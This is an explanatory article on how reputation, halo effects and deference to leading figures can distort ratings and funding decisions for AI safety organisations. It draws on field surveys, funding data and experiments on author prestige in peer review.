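# Prestige, halo effects and deference in ratings of AI safety work

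## Who rates AI safety work, and why reputation enters the ratings

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. People in the field test AI models, study their inner workings, draft policy and train newcomers. Philanthropic donors pay for much of this work. Donors deciding which projects to fund and job-seekers deciding where to spend years of their careers both rely on ratings. A rating is a score, rank or stated judgment of how good or useful a piece of work or an organisation is. Raters may be fellow researchers, survey respondents or grantmakers, who choose projects on a funder's behalf.

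A rating can reflect the quality of the work, but it can also reflect the founder's fame, a past job at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI), or the known opinion of a leading figure. AI safety has much less protection against this than many fields, where later results show when raters who relied on reputation were wrong.

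### The result nobody can observe

A safety project is supposed to make a catastrophe less likely, but nobody can tell from a single outcome whether the probability changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of ten lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%. Avoiding a catastrophe was likely even without the team, and if one happens, the team may still have lowered the chance by as much as it claimed. Detecting this difference by counting outcomes, at the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power), would take about 140 million histories with the project and as many without it. There is only one history, and the funder has to decide long before its outcome is known.

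A charity that hands out malaria nets can compare malaria cases in villages with and without them. AI safety organisations have to rely on less direct measures, such as papers, citations, former trainees in relevant jobs and laws that adopt their proposals. Anyone can check those numbers, but people still have to judge how much any of these things reduces the risk. Justen, Base and Li (2023), who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked AI safety experts what was going badly in the field. The answers included the lack of a framework for assessing plans to make AI systems act as people intend (alignment). Respondents also wanted better explanations of how a given research direction would reduce the risk.

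So raters judge work by substitutes, and they have no later result against which to check the substitute they chose.

### Surveys, grant decisions and soundings

Around 2022, the host of a podcast on AI risk research surveyed people about 24 alignment resources, including courses, books, newsletters, training camps and his own podcast. Respondents ticked the resources they had spent more than half an hour on. They rated each of these from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful), and said how likely they were to recommend it to two people: a friend new to the field and a paid alignment researcher. Of the 139 people who described themselves, 30 had paid jobs in technical alignment research. Ratings were included in 99 entries.

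The half-hour rule meant that each rater knew at least something about what they rated. The host also had many other people promote the survey, so that respondents would not realise he was behind it and adjust their answers about his podcast. Paid researchers rated AI Safety Camp, a training programme, highest for usefulness, with an average of 3.7. They gave the host's podcast 3.3 as a recommendation to peers but 1.9 as a recommendation to newcomers, so they were evidently not giving it one overall grade. The samples were tiny, though. One bootcamp's perfect 4.0 as a recommendation to newcomers came from two ratings.

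For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to judge the relative value of various goods. The unit was one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. A respondent might say that one new AI journalist was worth two such researchers. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses and excluded the rest, mostly because the respondent had failed a comprehension question. One of the goods was $1 million in the hands of a smart grantmaker with the right values, so the answers could be converted into dollars. The median was $125,000 per researcher, with a wide spread.

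He then weighted the answers by each respondent's experience, by how respected they were and by his own trust in them, and the results barely changed. Respected respondents may have looked at the evidence and reached the same view as everyone else, or everyone else may have adopted the respected respondents' view long before, in which case reweighting changes nothing because they all hold the same opinion. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Reputation also had little chance to affect the answers, since respondents mostly valued kinds of good (a think tank, a video explainer, an academic) rather than particular organisations.

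Commenters found other weaknesses. The median answers implied that improving US government policy on AI by five percentage points was worth about as much as 13 technical academics, and one reader objected that people from the alignment community were massively overrating that community relative to the US government. If he was right, all 50 respondents may have shared the same bias, and averaging their answers would not have removed it. Others replied that "five percentage points" was too vague to value. A commenter who described selection at MATS from the inside added that scholars had repeatedly contributed more or less than staff expected, even after staff had reviewed their research plans. If staff misjudge scholars that often, outsiders relying on a summary are unlikely to do better.

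Grantmakers rate AI safety work by deciding what to fund. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they solicit proposals, look for interesting work themselves and help start new projects where they see gaps. Outsiders see most of their judgments only as a grant or the absence of one.

Some organisations gather expert opinion more informally. Justen and colleagues sent their questions to 54 experts and heard back from 19. They warned readers to treat the results as the views of experts whom experienced staff at their organisation already knew well. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about what talent the field needed, and chose which organisations to include based on its own understanding of the field. In both cases the organisers chose whom to ask by their own sense of who mattered, so reputation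 had some influence before anyone gave an opinion.

### A small field with few funders

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the latest itemised headcount of the field, about 1,100 full-time equivalents. Roughly 600 do technical work, in 67 active organisations that average nine people each, and 500 do policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. He based the figures on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published output, and called the final numbers intuitive guesses. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years rose with each revision and suggested that the true current figure might be 50 to 100% higher; the author attributed part of the rise to a change in his model. Even if the estimate were doubled, the field would have fewer people than many single companies. MATS commissioned a fuller count in spring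 2026, and the contractor who did it wrote in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) that he expected a formal report later that year.

These people also work close together. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a field clustered in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where funders and researchers share a handful of buildings. Training programmes such as MATS depend on a close-knit group of donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money.

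Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of those donors. The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a running list of who gives what, puts its AI safety spending at $400 million in 2025 across 226 grants, against $60 million from the next funder listed, Longview Philanthropy. Transformer's figure is lower, a little over $205 million since January 2024, and probably covers a narrower set of grants. For 2026 the bulletin forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. If those forecasts hold, funding will be less concentrated, with Coefficient Giving's share of the three funders' total falling from about seven-eighths to five-eighths, but part of the new money will come from a foundation tied to a frontier lab.

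Very few people decide where AI safety funding goes. The *ai safety funder bulletin* estimates that about 30 of Coefficient Giving's 70 grant staff seem to focus on AI safety. They usually find grants through their own research instead of waiting for applications. Coefficient Giving also supports training programmes, events and coworking spaces, so it can fund a researcher's course, then their shared office, then their first job.

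METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do, is an example of how the institutions overlap. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and that it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose own founder had worked at OpenAI. The contractor who counted people in the field for MATS found one person in senior positions at four organisations, and learned that frequent funders often end up leading or advising the groups they fund. He saw nothing improper in this, but worried that he would count people twice.

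Descriptions of this network come partly from inside it. Transformer and 80,000 Hours both disclose that Coefficient Giving is their main funder. But there is some evidence that the network is not closed. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), written from within Coefficient Giving, credits much of the funder's success in building large new organisations to founders from outside its immediate networks, though this is the funder's account of its own record.

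As a result, someone asked to rate a project often has met its founder, has heard colleagues talk about it and shares a funder with it. Knowing someone also saves time. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a new research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that people he already knows are much easier to take on because he has to check strangers first.

### Halo, prestige and deference in one invented case

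A rater's private signal is the evidence about a project that the other raters lack, such as an error found in a proof or six months spent working beside the founder. An independent impression is what the rater would conclude from all their evidence about the project, setting aside what other people believe. A funder who collects ten ratings hopes to get ten independent impressions. Reputation can interfere in three ways, which are easy to confuse because all of them may end in the same high score.

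Tern Research, a hypothetical organisation with six staff, publishes tests meant to reveal whether an AI model hides its abilities during evaluation. Its founder used to lead a team at a frontier lab. A funder asks three people to score Tern from 0 to 10 on the rigour of its research and on how well it is run.

Anna reads Tern's first report line by line, thinks it superb and gives it 9 for rigour. She knows nothing about how Tern is run, but she assumes that an organisation that writes this well must be well run, so she gives it 9 for management too. This is the halo effect, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to pull their scores on separate criteria towards it. It can occur with a single rater and an organisation that isn't famous. Anna formed her impression from the work, and her score for rigour may be right. But her score for management comes from the same impression, so the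 funder is mistaken when it treats the two scores as separate evidence.

Ben has twenty minutes and doesn't open the report. He sees where the founder used to work and gives two scores of 8. The former employer is a prestige cue, a visible sign of standing that a rater can use without examining the work. Such cues can be informative. If frontier labs hire carefully, a former team lead is more likely than a stranger to do sound research, so 8 may be a sensible guess. But the funder has already read the founder's CV, so it learns nothing new from Ben's scores.

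Chloe does read the report, and notices that Tern ran its tests on far too few examples to support the conclusion. Her independent impression of its rigour is a 4. Then she remembers that a famous researcher has publicly praised Tern. She decides he must have seen something she missed, and writes 8. This is deference, which means adopting another person's judgment because it is theirs rather than because one has checked the reasons. Deferring may be wise if the researcher does know more, but the funder never learns what Chloe noticed about the sample size. And if the researcher relied on the founder's CV, Ben's 8 and Chloe's 8 are both based on the same line of that CV.

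The three errors have different remedies. Removing the founder's name and employer would change Ben's score but not Anna's. Anna would no longer give her second 9 if the funder asked her what she knew about Tern's management. Chloe would have reported her 4 if she had written it down before thinking of anyone else's opinion. Real cases mix these errors. A prestige cue can create the first good impression that a halo then spreads, and a leading figure's praise can become a prestige cue once a project prints it on its website.

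### Direct and borrowed evidence

The direct evidence about ratings of AI safety work consists of surveys like the podcast host's and the blogger's, records of who funds and employs whom, and what people in the field say about their own and one another's judgments, including in a public dispute over research into the inner workings of models. This is good evidence that raters work in conditions where reputation could affect their ratings by all three routes, but it does not measure how much any of them changes a score. No one appears to have published an experiment in which raters saw the same piece of AI safety work under different names, or with and without a leading researcher's verdict attached.

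Most of what is known about the size of these effects comes from experiments of that kind in other fields. Their numbers may not carry over directly to AI safety, where a rater is more likely than a reviewer at a large scientific conference to know the people behind the work. Knowing them could strengthen the effect by giving reputation more chances to influence the rating, or weaken it because the rater knows first-hand what they have done before. Hiding authors' identities would also be harder, since in a field of one or two thousand people a reader can often guess who wrote a report from its topic alone.

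## The halo effect: how one overall impression spreads across separate scores

A funder asks for separate scores on research, management and other criteria to learn where an organisation is strong and where it is weak. A halo effect defeats that purpose because the rater uses one overall impression to score criteria they haven't examined, as Anna did with her second 9 for the invented Tern Research.

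Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, distinguished a weak form of the effect from a strong one. In the weak form, as in Anna's case, the rater guesses at qualities they know little about or interprets ambiguous evidence to fit the impression. For example, a founder who decides everything alone may seem decisive to an admirer and autocratic to anyone else. In the strong form, the impression changes the rater's judgment even of qualities they have enough evidence to judge separately. This form is harder to avoid because it distorts scores that raters believe they have based on evidence.

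### Two equally good organisations

A simple equation describes the effect:

score on criterion k = true value on k + (halo weight × overall impression) + noise

The overall impression is how many points better or worse than a typical organisation the rater thinks this one is. The halo weight is the fraction of that impression added to each score, and a rater with a weight of zero has no halo. Noise covers everything else, such as a misread paragraph. It varies between criteria and is as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

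Suppose a rater compares Tern with Plover, another invented organisation. Both deserve 5 out of 10 for research, 6 for management, 4 for theory of change (the explanation of how their work would reduce the risk) and 7 for openness about methods and mistakes. Tern has a famous founder, and the rater's overall impression of it is 3 points above typical. Plover's founder is unknown, and the rater's overall impression of it is typical. With a halo weight of 0.5, Tern gains 1.5 points on every criterion and Plover gains nothing.

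| Criterion | True value of both | Tern's halo | Tern's noise | Tern's score | Plover's noise | Plover's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 7.0 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Management | 6 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 7.0 | +1.0 | 7.0 |
| Theory of change | 4 | +1.5 | +1.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 | 4.5 |
| Openness | 7 | +1.5 | −1.0 | 7.5 | −1.0 | 6.0 |
| Average | 5.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 5.5 |

The two organisations tie on management because noise favoured Plover, so a funder who looked only at that row would notice nothing wrong. But Tern leads by 1.5 points on average, and the halo effect accounts for the whole lead. With a halo that large, Plover could be a full point better on every criterion and still get a lower average score.

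Asking about more criteria would not help. The average of all the scores is:

average score = average true value + (halo weight × overall impression) + average noise

Noise partly cancels out in an average. If it typically shifts a single score by 1 point, it shifts an average of 4 scores by about 0.5 and an average of 100 scores by about 0.1. But the halo adds the same 1.5 points to every score, so it adds 1.5 points to the average. A funder who used 100 criteria instead of 4 would get a much steadier average that seemed more trustworthy but was still 1.5 points too high. More raters would help only if their overall impressions erred in different directions, which is unlikely when they have all heard of the same founder.

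The equation includes the true value in every score, a simplification that matters for AI safety. A rater who has never seen how an organisation is run can only start from what is typical and add the halo, so their score for its management contains no information beyond their overall impression. The halo weight is probably also larger for criteria on which the rater has less evidence. Raters can read an AI safety organisation's papers, but few can watch its managers at work and nobody can observe how much it reduces the risk, so a halo can most affect the scores for management and theory of change.

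### Thorndike's officers

Thorndike (1920), the psychologist who named the effect, saw the pattern in a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial corporations. Estimates of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability correlated very highly, and all to about the same degree. He found the same thing when army officers rated their subordinates. One flight commander rated 137 aviation cadets, and his scores for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with his scores for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores don't tend to rise and fall together, and 1 means that they do so perfectly.) An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives another of Thorndike's figures, a correlation of 0.67 between general ability as an officer and ability to fly.

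Thorndike thought these correlations were "too high and too even" to reflect the men's actual qualities. They seemed too high because a clever cadet isn't necessarily strong, and too even because intelligence should be related much more closely to some qualities than to others. A rater's general feeling about each man, by contrast, would affect all his scores alike. Thorndike's inference is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about how closely such qualities are really related.

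People and organisations may be good at several things. A capable founder may hire both capable researchers and capable managers, and then honest scores for research and management will correlate. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that scores can also correlate because raters have different tastes. In AI safety, one rater may admire fast experimental work and informal management, while another prefers careful theory and formal procedures. If fast experimental teams also tend to be informal, each rater's scores for research and management will correlate, even though neither score influenced the other.

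Psychologists, following a 1981 review by William Cooper, call the correlation that really exists among the qualities "true halo" and the part added by the rater's impression "illusory halo". The equation shows how hard it is to separate the two using scores alone. Suppose true values and noise have equal variance across organisations. If research and management quality are perfectly correlated and there is no illusory halo, scores for the two will have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation will also be 0.5 if the two qualities are uncorrelated but the halo term has twice the variance of the true values.

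### The warm and the cold lecturer

Nisbett and Wilson avoided this problem by changing the overall impression while keeping the qualities the same. They showed 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan a seven-minute video interview with a lecturer, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly strong accent. Half the students saw him answer questions warmly, saying for example that he encouraged and enjoyed class discussion. The other half saw him answer the same questions coldly, saying that he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. The students rated on an eight-point scale how much they would like him, then rated how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

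Average liking was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. A large majority of the students who saw the warm interview found his appearance appealing, while a large majority of those who saw the cold one found it irritating. They split the same way on his mannerisms. About half of the warm-interview group liked his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold-interview group found it irritating.

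If the two groups were about equal in size, the paper's test statistics imply that the warm interview raised liking by about 1.6 standard deviations and ratings of the three attributes by 0.7 to 0.9. So ratings of features that were supposed to be identical rose about half as much as liking did. That ratio is close to the weight of 0.5 in the Tern example, but there is no reason to expect the same figure when a grantmaker scores an AI safety organisation.

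The lecturer might have smiled more in the warm interview, which would have made him look better. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the videos without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. With so few students, this check could have missed a small difference, but it would probably have caught one large enough to explain the whole effect on appearance. The silent videos could not show whether his accent had changed.

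The students were unaware of this effect. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the original group whether liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether those other ratings had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold interview said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, which reversed the actual direction of influence. In conversation afterwards most students continued to deny any influence, some heatedly. One insisted that she had judged his appearance before he began talking and stuck to that judgment.

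Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who make rules on blind review and conflicts of interest should not rely on reviewers' assurances that they can judge independently, even when the reviewers are honest. If AI safety raters resemble the students Nisbett and Wilson studied, a grantmaker's sincere statement that a founder's reputation didn't affect their scores is weak evidence that it didn't.

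It is less clear whether ratings of AI safety work resemble the students' ratings. The students rated how appealing they found a man's looks and voice, which is largely a matter of taste. A rater deciding whether 20 test cases can support a conclusion has less freedom to be swayed. Nisbett and Wilson describe a closer case, a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay more highly when they believed that an attractive woman had written it. The effect was especially strong when the essay was poor. The next section covers experiments that are closer still, in which the author's name on a scientific paper is changed.

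### Separating true halo from illusory halo

The lecturer experiment shows that illusory halo exists, but not how much of it occurs in ordinary ratings. To measure that, researchers need true scores from another source. For *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, 14 expert judges carefully rated people performing two jobs on videotape. The researchers used the average of these ratings as each performer's true score and compared the ratings of 146 college students with it. The experts agreed almost perfectly, with a median correlation of 0.97, which the researchers took as indirect evidence that they were right. But experts who shared the same halo would also agree. This would be a serious worry in AI safety, where the obvious experts often know the people they would be rating.

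*Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* reports an experiment in which people watched sets of videotapes where the qualities being rated were correlated to very different degrees. These differences had only a small effect on how closely the viewers' scores correlated, and only extreme differences showed up reliably. So when a rater gives an AI safety organisation similar marks for research and management, a funder learns little about whether the two really go together. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, did not find that raters' overall impressions distorted specific scores more or less when the qualities were more closely related.

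Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, discuss several studies in which scores correlated less than the qualities themselves did. Under the equation, the raters could still have had a halo, because noise can weaken the correlation by more than the halo strengthens it. Suppose two qualities have a true correlation of 0.8, noise has the same variance as the true values, and the halo term has half that variance. The scores will have a correlation of only 0.52. A funder therefore cannot conclude that a panel of raters is free of halo just because its scores differ from one criterion to the next.

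A later review, *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, concluded that every major element of the standard account was wrong or problematic, including the belief that halo is harmful and that raters should avoid it. It called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research. The criticism applies most strongly to studies that treat correlated scores as errors, as Thorndike did. It applies less to the lecturer experiment, because that result doesn't depend on an assumption about how closely a man's warmth and accent should correlate.

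The critics are also right that a halo can sometimes make a score more accurate. If well-written research usually comes from well-run organisations, Anna's guess about Tern's management may be closer to the truth than a neutral 5.

### Company reputations and the financial halo

The closest parallel to rating AI safety organisations is the annual survey of America's most admired companies that the business magazine Fortune started in the early 1980s. In both cases, raters judge organisations in their own field, mostly from outside. *Do Investors Mistake a Good Company for a Good Investment?* (Antunovich and Laster, 1998) reports that Fortune asks thousands of executives, outside directors and financial analysts to rate the ten largest firms in their own industry. They score each firm from 0 to 10 on eight attributes, which are quality of management, quality of products, innovation, long-term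 investment value, financial soundness, ability to attract and keep talented people, social responsibility, and use of corporate assets. The firm's overall rating is the average of the eight scores.

The eight scores tend to rise and fall together. *Under Construction*, by Bermiss, Zajac and King, cites an analysis of the 1985 survey in which a single underlying factor accounted for most of what all eight measured. Apple later came first on all nine attributes of Fortune's worldwide survey for many years. In *Assessing business performance*, Collins suspects that another company was better on at least one of them, and says the raters "just give their general impression nine times."

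Several of the eight criteria are partly financial, so a profitable firm should do well on them. High profits are not direct evidence of social responsibility, but Bermiss and colleagues note that past financial success raises those scores too, which is a clearer sign of a halo effect. They also report a correlation of 0.82 between analysts' and executives' ratings. This may be because both groups know the firms well, or because both have read the same financial results.

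In *Removing the Financial Performance Halo From Fortunes Most Admired Companies*, Brown and Perry (1994) estimated that past financial results explained 55% of the variation in overall ratings in the 1991 survey. To try to remove the halo effect, they predicted each firm's rating from its financial results and subtracted the prediction from the actual rating. For example, a firm with a predicted rating of 7.0 and an actual rating of 7.4 has an adjusted rating of +0.4.

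Later estimates of how much financial performance influences reputation ratings are smaller. Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer (2011), in *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance*, found a far weaker link in more recent surveys, and found that the result depends on whether researchers allow for differences between industries. Tracey, Kabanoff and Newton (2011), in *Managerial Cognition and Reputation*, cite Roberts and Dowling's estimate that past financial performance explains about 15% of relative reputation. The halo itself may not have shrunk. Bermiss and colleagues found that raters also relied on newer measures of financial success as these came into fashion, so a general impression may survive while its source changes.

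Brown and Perry's method also removes some true information about management along with the halo, because good managers tend to make profits and the method removes everything profits can predict. Antunovich and Laster found that the unadjusted ratings did contain such information. From 1983 to 1996, shares in the most admired tenth of firms beat comparable shares by 3.2% in the year after each survey and by 8.3% over three years.

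A funder could try the same adjustment on AI safety organisations by predicting each organisation's scores from its founder's fame and subtracting the predictions from the actual scores. This would penalise founders who had become famous for doing good work. The funder could not find out how often that happened, because AI safety organisations have no share price against which to test the original or adjusted scores.

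## How an author's name and institution change a rating

A funder who wants to correct a rating for fame needs to know how much fame changes ratings. Researchers have measured this for scientific papers by showing different reviewers the same paper under different names. The studies come from finance, medicine, economics and computer science. Those closest to AI safety cover general machine-learning papers, so applying any figure in this section to AI safety work is an extrapolation.

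### Evidence of quality or unearned credit

A rater can rarely check everything in a report. They probably won't rerun the code, and they can't see whether the team tried ten analyses and published the most flattering one. A famous name can help them guess, as the founder's old job helped Ben when he rated the invented Tern Research. A rater who uses the name only as evidence combines it with what they learn from the report:

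estimate = w × quality the report seems to have + (1 − w) × average quality of work by similar authors

The weight w that a rater should put on their own judgment of a report is 0 if they learn nothing from reading it and 1 if they can judge it perfectly. Suppose reports by famous teams deserve 7 out of 10 on average, reports by unknown teams deserve 5, and the rater thinks this one looks like a 6. With a w of 0.5, the rater should give it 6.5 if a famous team wrote it and 5.5 if an unknown team did. A rater who reads more carefully, with a w of 0.9, should give it 6.1 and 5.9 in the same two cases.

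A rater may also give a famous author extra credit, say half a point, on top of anything the name indicates about quality. Careful reading does not shrink this bonus, and the rater would still add it if they knew for certain that a lesser-known author's report was equally good.

Showing raters the same paper under two different names measures both effects at once. In the example, a rater with a w of 0.5 and a half-point bonus would score the famous version 1.5 points higher, and an experimenter would see only that total. Separating the two parts takes further evidence, such as whether the gap shrinks when raters can see more of the work, or whether accepted work by unknown authors later turns out better than accepted work by famous ones. The distinction matters for judging a rater's fairness, but it matters less to a funder collecting many ratings, because even raters who use the name sensibly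 all add the same evidence to the average.

### One finance paper under three author lines

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct experiment. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had written a finance paper together. Other researchers had cited Smith's work about 54,000 times and Inoua's 42 times. Both men worked at Chapman University. Nobody had posted or presented the paper, so reviewers couldn't find its authors by searching for it.

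The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw Smith named as the corresponding author, some saw Inoua, and some saw no name. Both men wrote the paper, so neither name was false.

The main comparison uses 313 reviewers whose invitations didn't name an author, so they could learn the name only from the manuscript. Of those who saw Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. About 21% of those who saw Smith's name wanted to accept the paper without changes, compared with 2% in each of the other two groups.

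Reviewers also answered six routine questions, such as whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions. Smith's name raised the answers to all six, including the one about whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers can see the figures for themselves, so w should be close to 1 and a famous name should add almost no information. The rise in that answer therefore suggests that at least part of the effect was unearned credit, much like the halo effect in the lecturer experiment. Huber and colleagues offer the halo effect as a plausible explanation but say that they cannot test it with their data. They found no sign that heavily cited reviewers were less affected by the name than others.

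The name also affected whether researchers agreed to review. Of those who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The acceptance rate was about a quarter higher with Smith's name than with no name. The small drop for Inoua could easily be due to chance.

This is why the main comparison leaves out reviewers who saw a name in the invitation. They had chosen to review a paper by Smith or by Inoua, and people who make that choice may not judge like everyone else. The full results suggest that they don't:

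| Name in invitation | Name on manuscript | Reports | Advised rejection | Advised acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 18% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 51% |

Reviewers who knew from the start that the paper was Inoua's were less likely to reject it than those who found out later. Their 52% rejection rate was not statistically significantly different from the 48% for the anonymous paper. So in ordinary reviewing, where the invitation names the author, Smith would keep nearly all of his advantage over an anonymous author, while Inoua might be at very little disadvantage.

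Huber and colleagues attribute the milder reviews to self-selection, but harsh reviewers declining to take part cannot fully explain them. Naming Inoua in the invitation reduced the share of reviewers who accepted it by only about 7% relative to anonymous invitations. Even if every missing reviewer would have advised rejection, the rejection rate would have fallen from 65% to about 63%, not to 52%. Inoua's name may have attracted some lenient reviewers while putting off some harsh ones, or reviewers may react differently to a name they have known about for weeks. The difference could also be due to chance, since it was barely statistically significant.

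The experiment used one paper and an extreme contrast in fame. Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned, so Huber and colleagues could not rule out that racial discrimination contributed to the effect. The reviewers also knew that their reports would be part of a study of peer review, but they didn't know what it was testing. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

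### A computer science conference and other peer-review studies

*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment on papers submitted to WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Two of the researchers were helping to run the conference and had to decide whether to start hiding authors' names from reviewers. They assigned each paper four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not.

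Reviewers first bid for the papers they wanted to review. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that those who could see names bid for about 22% fewer papers and favoured papers from top universities and companies. Names affected which work people chose to look at, as in the finance experiment.

Names then affected the reviews. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* reports the effect in odds, the chance that a reviewer recommends a paper divided by the chance that they don't. Visible names multiplied the odds by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. A 50% chance of a favourable review would rise to about 62% for a paper with a famous author, or 68% for one from a top company. The odds that a reviewer would not advise rejection were about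 3.2 times as high when the paper carried Smith's name as when it was anonymous.

Because both groups rated the same papers, better work at top institutions cannot by itself explain the difference. Bidding may explain some of it, since reviewers who could see names chose their papers partly by institution, and a paper from a famous company may have gone to people who already admired the company. Huber and colleagues point out this problem and add that conference reviewers often have several papers to finish by one deadline, which tempts them to judge a paper by its author's name. *The role of author identities in peer review* refers readers to further published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

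Results elsewhere are less consistent. Huber and colleagues describe an experiment by Okike and others in which reviewers rated an invented submission more favourably when they could see the names of its two prominent authors. They also describe a 1982 study by Peters and Ceci, who took 12 articles that psychology journals had already published, replaced the authors and institutions with fictitious ones, and sent them back to the same journals. The journals recognised three as resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine. But if acceptance depends partly on luck, the journals would have rejected many of these articles the second time even with the original authors' names on them.

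Later papers disagree about what a 1991 experiment at the American Economic Review found. Huber and colleagues write that hiding names made no significant difference to authors at top-ranked departments, while Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, cite the experiment as showing that hiding names significantly lowered those authors' acceptance rates. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports the finding in its title for ratings of abstracts. Huber and colleagues also summarise work by Card and DellaVigna, who found the opposite of a prestige bonus, in that reviewers and editors at four leading economics journals seemed to demand more of authors who had already published a lot.

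This disagreement is unsurprising because few researchers can run a proper experiment. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that journals and conferences usually forbid authors from submitting a paper to two places at once, and that organisers can't freely experiment with decisions that affect people's careers. Most experiments therefore cover only one journal or conference.

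In Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), researchers summarising their own study report that hiding names reduced prestige bias less than they had hoped and made reviewers disagree more about the same paper. They describe the added disagreement as a loss of reliability. But seeing the same famous name gives reviewers a reason to agree that is unrelated to the paper's content, so some of the lost agreement may have been of little use to a funder.

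### Machine-learning papers with names that reviewers could look up

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post their papers online before and during review, usually on the preprint server arXiv. A reviewer who has seen the preprint, or searches for it, knows who wrote the paper. ICLR also publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Two groups used these records in 2026 to study the effect of prestige without running an experiment on human reviewers. Neither group reported separate results for AI safety papers.

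In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. They classed a paper as "open" if its preprint appeared before reviewing began and "blind" if no preprint appeared until after the decisions, and they set aside papers posted in between. Among papers with a final decision, 38% were open and 49% were blind.

The researchers ranked institutions in ten tiers. They used a world ranking for universities and an AI model's judgment for companies, with Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of the top tier. Then they calculated how much a paper's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose with each tier. A paper usually has several authors, so they did this for the first author, for the author at the most prestigious institution and for the average of all authors.

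| Whose institution counts | Rise per tier, blind | Rise per tier, open | Extra rise from bottom to top tier when open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| Most prestigious author | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.14 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.19 |

Ratings rose with prestige even when reviewers had no preprint to look up. This rise probably reflects mostly better papers, although some reviewers may have guessed the authors. In the last row, it is about 70% as large as the rise among open papers. The remaining 0.19 points between the lowest and highest tiers might be due to visible names. Reviewers could only choose even numbers, so 0.19 points is equivalent to about one reviewer in ten choosing a rating one step higher. The difference between the two rises was statistically significant when prestige was measured by the average of all authors or by the most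 prestigious author, but not when it was measured by the first author.

A small shift in ratings matters most for papers near the acceptance threshold. Among open papers, each step up in the most prestigious author's tier went with a 2.5 percentage point higher chance of an average rating of at least 4.5. The increase was 0.2 points for a rating of at least 2 and 0.3 points for at least 7. These figures may partly reflect real differences in quality. They also don't show that reviewers rely on names more when they are unsure. Most papers have middling ratings, so adding the same small amount to every rating would push far more papers past 4.5 than past 7.

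When reviewers' scores don't settle whether to accept a paper, a senior reviewer called an area chair decides. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) compared 10,416 such borderline papers from 2019 to 2025, though its prestige results only cover 2021 onwards because earlier records lack affiliations. The researchers divided their data into two parts. Papers with no author from a top-25 computer science institution were accepted less often than others with the same scores, by 0.5 percentage points in one part and 1.6 in the other.

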